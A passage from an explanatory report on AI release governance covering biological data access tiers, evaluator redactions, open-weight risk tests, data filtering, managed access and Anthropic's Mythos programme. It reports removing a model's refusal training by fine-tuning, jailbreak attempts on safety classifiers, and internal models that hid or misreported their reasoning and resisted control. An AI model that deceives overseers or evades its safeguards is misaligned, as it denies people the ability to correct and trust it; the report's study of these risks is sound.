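| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. If they train a model there on the most hazardous data, the operator should stop them from removing the weights. These restrictions let the provider keep the control it would lose under an ordinary download agreement once the file had left.

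The levels would cover only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write clear classification rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Scientists would classify their projects before collecting data, and a committee would check the classification. The rules would apply to companies as well as universities, unlike many American research rules, which bind only those who take government money.

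The case for the levels depends on whether a model needs such data to become dangerous. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, predicted poorly how mutations would affect human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including people.

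Some of the scheme's authors also tried the reverse, fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences left out of the training data and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This supports the link between data and ability, but it also shows how easily others can undo a developer's precautions. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's authors, argues that legitimate researchers should have the data but nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

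These experiments measured prediction, and designing a working virus is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that the most useful data for an attacker links a virus's genes to its behaviour. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow, and if these models improve, the levels would restrict the wrong data. Older sequences would also stay online, so the scheme could slow the development of new abilities but could not remove existing ones.

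Another objection is that the rules could lead to more deaths in an epidemic. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), discusses what might have happened if the levels had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January. Within weeks, others were measuring how it attaches to human cells, producing the kind of data that BDL-3 or BDL-4 would restrict. Moderna and BioNTech were using such work to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

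The scheme allows for this by having an expert panel lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak was, and the panel might not yet have met. The blog post supports the scheme in general but proposes an exception that would not require the panel to act first. For example, the restrictions could lapse automatically when doctors report a new virus spreading between people, and the panel could later restore them. This would release dangerous data in some false alarms, but a delay at the start of a real pandemic would probably be worse.

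### When the reason is commercial

The virus scheme requires a stated danger and an outside decision about what to withhold, but a company can withhold a result without either. Its reasons may be good, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is taking a safety precaution or protecting a trade secret.

Many AI companies appear to publish little research. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a preprint posted in July 2026 by John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done, and his colleagues. According to the report, they examined all 317 AI companies that had been privately held and worth over $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had published no journal articles, conference papers, reviews or preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. The rest had published 2,077 in total. OpenAI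 alone received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had published five or more of these papers.

The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies announce their models and release code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says the important question is whether a company has released enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it. The sample also leaves out companies that were always listed on a stock exchange or belonged to a larger group. Some firms in the sample may sell products built on other companies' models and have little research of their own to report.

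Commercial motives are enough to explain much of a low count. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies often gain little by revealing a technical advance. The industry now sees Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models as a warning, because nobody paid Google for using the design. A low count alone does not show that companies used to publish more, or that they are hiding anything dangerous.

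Academic publishing, by contrast, has become more open. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The two findings are compatible, because conference papers can become easier to check while companies leave their most valuable work unpublished.

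Secrecy could make AI safer if it slowed the spread of dangerous methods. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that it reliably makes AI safer, since both published and secret research can speed up the development of models that cause serious harm. A company that keeps a method secret still uses it to make its next model stronger, which gives the company an advantage over competitors while the public loses a chance to anticipate future developments.

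An outsider can distinguish the two motives by looking at what the company does with the withheld material. If the company is trying to prevent misuse, it should be willing to show the material in confidence to a regulator or an independent expert who can judge the risk. It should also be willing to publish embarrassing facts that would help neither attackers nor competitors. A refusal to do either suggests that safety is not the main reason for withholding the material.

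### Who controls an evaluator's report

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators read confidential material on the public's behalf and publish conclusions about it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

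This arrangement works only if the evaluator can publish what it finds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might pass secrets to rivals. The companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

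*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to the work need its approval to publish until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it usually cuts only secret details, does not seek a veto over entire reports, and lets evaluators tell readers about any large cuts. The two people said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

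Another person told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can be the same facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap became clear in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

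That reason could be about safety, commerce or both. Someone who fears that companies are developing AI too quickly has grounds to keep a faster method from other companies. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers cannot tell from the stated reason or the redactions which motive led to the decision.

The agreement did protect readers in some ways. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

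They still have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone can rerun the check on Google's zero-knowledge proof. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Other experts, who cannot see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

Some redactions have mattered less. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic gave it a version that included five passages redacted from the public one, according to METR (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

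A company can also mislead readers by carefully choosing its own public wording, without cutting anything from an evaluator's report. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

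The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Knowing that the figure was 1.97 would help a competitor very little, so protecting trade secrets is a poor excuse for the vaguer wording.

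## Deciding how widely to release a model

Once the company in the medical example has trained its model, it has to decide who may use it and in what form. Each step from internal use towards published weights lets more people use the model and gives the company less control over what they do with it.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range between "closed" and "open" into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. A fully closed system stays inside the company, and outsiders may not know it exists. Next come staged release, hosted access through a web page, access through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model) and downloadable weights. A fully open release adds everything else, including the training data and code. Staged release,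 which OpenAI used for GPT-2, is mainly a way of moving between levels, so most decisions today are about the other four forms of access.

| Form of access | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, if it keeps records | The model and its safeguards | The whole model |
| Hosted access | Requests and answers | The model, filters and usage limits, for everyone at once | Any customer's account, or the whole service |
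| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the data that customers upload | Also the kinds of training it accepts | Also a customer's altered version |
| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing, unless a hosting company helps | Only later versions, which users may ignore | The official download, but no existing copies |

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a company hosting a model can identify its users and limit how much they use it. It cannot always tell what they intend, since a request to find flaws in a program might come from the program's maker or from a thief. This control also has drawbacks for customers, who must send their data to the developer and may not be told when it changes the model. The start-up might find that its assistant suggests different doses, even though the start-up has changed nothing.

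Hosted fine-tuning is riskier because a customer's training can override the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. The developer still keeps the weights and can inspect the training data, add examples of safe behaviour and test the result. But the start-up would have to upload its patient records, which a hospital might not allow.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights may not get to choose the date. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

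Even then, many people who can download a model cannot run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the graphics chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, would cost at least $200,000. Renting is cheaper, and the barrier doesn't last, because models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings. Conversely, a simple chat page lets people who could never install a model use a hosted one. A fraudster with no technical skill may therefore gain more from a badly guarded website than from published weights.

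### The marginal-risk test

Many discussions of open weights stall because one person lists the harm a model could do and another replies that people can already cause that harm without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. The test has six steps, which the mailbox fraud can illustrate.

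1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources. A criminal gang might use the model to search stolen mailboxes and write false invoices.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Gangs already read stolen mail and write such invoices by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters and a telephone call before paying.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk. It might let the gang search a thousand mailboxes in the time it now spends on ten. The comparison should include hosted models, whose safeguards also fail.
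5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Banks could, for instance, delay the first payment to an unfamiliar account.
6. State the assumptions, such as how quickly the cost of running the model will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. In two preliminary assessments, they also judged that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual pictures of real people, because users could fine-tune the models on a particular person and run them on a phone, and that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws.

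The judgement about software assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and that the balance between them would not change dramatically. That judgement now looks out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test for every model it releases, even for old threats.

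The US government adopted a similar test in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. The third condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, because a restriction cannot recall models that have already been released.

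The main weakness of comparing a new model with those already open is that every release raises the standard of comparison for the next. Suppose developers may publish a model if it scores no more than two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biological skills. The best open model scores 40, and experts consider 60 dangerous. Ten successive releases could each add two points and be allowed, but the tenth would reach 60.

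NTIA warned against this reasoning, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The obvious remedy is to add a fixed limit on risk that applies to every release, whatever is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai developed with the safety organisation Concordia AI, combines limits on unacceptable outcomes with an assessment of marginal risk. It recommends setting warning levels lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can do so little once the weights are released.

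A ceiling works only if somebody can measure how close a model is to it. The marginal-risk test also leaves out the benefits of release and unforeseen dangers, so Kapoor and colleagues do not offer it as a complete rule.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Most safety tests examine a model as its developer ships it, with its training to refuse harmful requests intact. These tests can badly understate the danger of publishing a model's weights, because users can then remove that training. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one.

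Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that the attacker had technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

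They compared the altered models mainly with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it meaningfully helps beginners create known threats.

| Area | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, four tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on three |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model |
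| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below human experts, despite training aimed at this skill |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Below o3, with little gain from the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, for gpt-oss or o3 |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from these results that the altered model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little to what was already available and went ahead with it.

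Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was fairly small and their software tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. They also warn that a series of small releases could add up to a high risk. Matching o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI can block a dangerous user of o3 but not of gpt-oss.

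The results provide little evidence about newer models. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss scores about 141, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. That gap is wider than the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet few developers seem to have copied OpenAI's approach. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 survey of the field, identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

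### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tests like OpenAI's measure how much harm a model could do after someone removes its safeguards. A developer can also try to limit the harmful knowledge a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data so that the model would never learn it.

They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. In another version, a small model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

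O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out, using up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted well throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, for example from a web search. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and retrained the model. The models were also small, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI tried a milder measure when training gpt-oss, roughly halving the material from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology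 as a similar one trained without that reduction.

Newer research suggests that developers can strengthen the effect. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge while it was learning everything else. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. They tested the method on medical text, which also shows its drawback, since the start-up could hardly build a medical assistant on a model that is hard to teach medicine.

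*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes whether missing knowledge alone explains the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, withstanding thousands of training steps can also give a false impression of safety, because that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering is cheap enough to be worth doing, but on this evidence it would deter amateurs more than a well-funded group.

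### Why publish the weights at all?

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Kapoor and colleagues note that much research on how models work and on their safety requires the weights. Researchers can also repeat old experiments on open models, whereas companies regularly retire hosted ones. But the weights do not reveal what data a model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data.

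Open weights also give customers more choice. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Some users would have no hosted product to buy. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants where there is no signal.

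The hospital would become independent of its suppliers. It could run the medical assistant in its own building, keep patients' records there and stay on a version that its doctors had tested. No foreign company or government could switch the assistant off. But if the hospital had to rent computers from a large cloud company to run the model, it would depend on that company instead.

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them. Suppose the model developer finds that its model garbles numbers in long records. If it hosts the model, it can correct the fault for every customer that day, but Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are published, a correction helps only the firms that install it. The same applies to a dangerous ability that nobody noticed before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path, describes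 open weights as having "no undo button" and warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

A developer can host a model now and publish the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Hosting first gives it time to watch how people use the model, though people who need the weights have to wait. A developer that is unsure therefore has a good reason to delay publishing the weights, but not to withhold them forever. In 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor ruling out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

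### How much time does withholding buy?

NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, the lag between the best closed models and open ones. The lag shows roughly how long a developer can keep an ability out of general circulation by withholding a model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate for cybersecurity by the UK's AI Security Institute.

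| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These estimates are based on different tests, so they do not show a clear trend. But open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall, so a developer should probably check how far they lag in the specific ability it is worried about.

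Suppose a company finishes a model that is as good as any in the world at finding software flaws. If it publishes the weights, attackers have them the same day. If it only hosts the model, an equally good open model should appear six or seven months later. But if a competitor's hosted model had reached the same level two months earlier, open-weight developers would already have had two months to catch up, and the company would gain only four or five months by not publishing. In general, the time gained is the lag between the best hosted models and equally good open ones, minus the time by which the company trails the leader. It is zero if an open model is already as good.

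Half a year would be valuable against software flaws, because software makers could find and repair many of them in that time, provided the company gave them early access to the hosted model. They could also shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, a gap that GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox. Half a year would help much less against invoice fraud, because no patch can fix it.

The calculation also assumes that other developers keep publishing. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models and another open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi and no other open model was better than Ergo, the lag would have been almost twice as long. The leading open-weight developer's decision can therefore affect everyone, but a developer further back achieves little by being the only one to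 withhold a model.

### Models that nobody outside can use

A company might decide that no form of release is safe enough. In a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies held this view about their most advanced models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some said the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

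These sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models, so nobody else can check how serious the problem is. In their replies, neither company dismissed it. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also said that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

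Withholding a model protects mainly against misuse by outsiders. A company's own staff may still use it to write software and run experiments, which requires giving it access to the company's computers. If the model evades its instructions, it can do damage even though no customer has access to it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Thieves could also steal the weights, which would give unrestricted use of the model to the people most likely to misuse it.

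Rules that take effect on release do not cover any of this. For example, because the EU AI Act excludes research and development, a model that never reaches the market may escape its duties. The marginal-risk test does not help either, because it measures what a release would newly allow the public to do, and an unreleased model allows them nothing new. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for a related reason, having found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. By the same reasoning, keeping the weights private would not reduce it much.

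The people Mills interviewed were debating several responses. One is for companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell only products built with them, such as tools for science or office work. This would limit misuse but leave the internal risks unchanged. The model developer would also become the application developer in every field it entered. In the medical example, the company could sell its own assistant, and the start-up would have no comparable model to build on.

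Others want companies to stop training stronger models. That would deal with the internal risk directly, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors and might have little effect on the total danger. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on development, which would avoid this problem if competitors accepted them and somebody could verify that they complied.

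A more modest change would begin the checks earlier. The voluntary Berkeley guidance already applies to models a developer never plans to offer to outsiders. A binding version could require the company to test a new model, secure its weights and keep records of what it does before staff rely on it. Outside evaluators could then inspect those records, as METR's staff might do with their new access at Anthropic. The rule would need a starting point that an inspector could verify, such as the end of training or the first day employees use the model for anything other than testing.

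## Vetting users for restricted models

A company that considers a model too dangerous to sell to everyone can still offer it to people it has vetted. Toby Shevlane set out the basis for this in *Structured Access* (2022), which proposed that developers keep a risky model on their own computers and let people use it remotely, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 since 2020. The developer has to limit what people do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it, so the approach works best for hosted models.

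Managed access adds checks on users. The developer sets access tiers based on how dangerous a model's abilities are, defines who counts as a legitimate user, and verifies each applicant's identity and purpose. It places conditions on use, monitors approved users, and withdraws access from those who break the rules. Biosecurity specialists have written a detailed plan for these steps, and AI companies have tried them in cybersecurity.

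### Setting tiers and checking applicants

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for instance to predict a protein's shape. Carter and Butchello (2026) sort them into four levels of risk in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. The checks on a user depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user downloads the model or only sends it requests.

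| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
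| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, the vetting requirement is one step lower for a hosted model, because the developer can monitor use and intervene. Hosting also helps honest users who lack powerful computers or programming skills, so a hosted tool with light checks may reach more scientists than a free download.

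Developers choose a level by considering how someone could misuse the tool. They should consider a higher level if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. A proper assessment also requires knowledge of weapons and likely attackers, which many academic developers lack, so some will have to guess.

The checks become stricter with each level. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer checks an email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or inspect government identification, then look for publications or an employer with a relevant mission. To check a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

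Carter and Butchello modelled these checks on those of companies that make DNA to order. Because those companies ship physical material, they apply stricter checks when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's, often asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Under the framework, applicants who lack the usual evidence can therefore give a reasonable explanation instead. One expert the researchers interviewed wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to judge these explanations. Human review costs money, and a university group with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even simple checks going.

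Carter and Butchello propose that shared platforms host the tools and check users for developers. But foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. Some scientists might also hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

### Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal

Vetting applicants doesn't stop criminals from stealing an approved firm's account, so a developer also needs rules about how users protect their access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals fewer restrictions on its Claude models, requires every organisation to use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. Organisations that carry out simulated attacks must also run background checks on staff and control the devices they use.

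Other conditions limit how approved users may use a model. Anthropic's approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting that follows the software owner's rules. A firm that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate approval. OpenAI forbids approved users from testing systems without explicit permission or reselling access. Carter and Butchello recommend a licence that bans further sharing of downloaded biological tools at the two highest levels, although a licence cannot stop someone from copying a file.

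Monitoring can start with the number and pattern of a user's requests. A sudden surge might prompt another identity check, while a request for designs based on a dangerous pathogen might trigger a refusal or a call to the user. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these methods need more development. Monitoring requires the developer to keep customers' data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for Mythos models, with exceptions for some customers.

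Security researchers may not want to share their data, because it can reveal unpatched flaws and their own methods. In October 2026, OpenAI told members of its vetting programme that it would use data from some of their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that this angered users, who feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. A developer could avoid such a dispute by stating from the start what data it keeps, who may read it and when it will delete it.

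Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it act quickly, but a firm wrongly accused of misuse depends on the judgement of the company that accused it. When access is used for critical security work, a developer should explain why it is restricting that access and let someone who wasn't part of the original review reconsider the case. If the danger is urgent, it could suspend the account in the meantime.

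### How many honest people does a good check refuse?

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model, and ten of them are malicious. The developer's check refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It admits one malicious applicant and refuses the other nine, along with about 500 honest applicants, so roughly 98% of the people it refuses are honest.

If a stricter check caught 99% of malicious applicants but refused 20% of honest ones, it would admit one malicious person in every ten such rounds instead of one in each, but it would turn away about 2,000 honest people each time. This tradeoff might be worthwhile for a model that can attack a power grid, but hardly for one that helps people read suspicious code. Tiers let the developer make this choice separately for each level of danger.

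Letting people reapply admits more honest applicants, but also more malicious ones. If everyone the original check refused tried once more, and the second result did not depend on the first, only about 25 honest applicants would remain shut out, while the expected number of malicious people admitted would rise from one to nearly two. In practice, an independent researcher without an employer may fail twice for the same reason, and a criminal may return with better forgeries. A reviewer should therefore ask for a different kind of evidence the second time.

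A developer can estimate how many applicants it wrongly refused by thoroughly investigating a random sample of its refusals. Counting the malicious people it admitted is much harder, because the careful ones may never trigger an alarm. This is another reason to continue monitoring after approval.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a narrower form of access in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a draft accidentally made public, Anthropic had warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and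 the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security, a trade news site.

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had similar models. But Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that unauthorised users also gained access to the model that month, partly by using a contractor's access.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version.

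Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Six independent firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Anthropic gave no similar breakdown for the partners' 10,000, which makes that total harder to assess.

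In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, working in areas such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools. The programme's roughly 200 members were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those expected to need access.

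### One model with two sets of safeguards

In that June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, saying that its safeguards were now ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from restricting its model to releasing a public version in less than three months.

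Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved users. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user receives a notice. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions. A US export directive soon forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

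This arrangement gives everyone most of the model's abilities and limits vetting to the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported switching to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes people writing letters and planning holidays. A biologist would have been switched far more often, since the classifiers initially flagged most biology questions. They might also have flagged questions put to the start-up's medical assistant.

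The arrangement is safe only if outsiders cannot get around the classifiers. Before release, people seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice an attack.

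In August, Anthropic found another way to widen access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. A hospital could use such a tool without being able to ask the model for an attack. The results can still help an attacker if they list flaws in the code, so the supplier must also check that the customer owns it.

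Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos themselves through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
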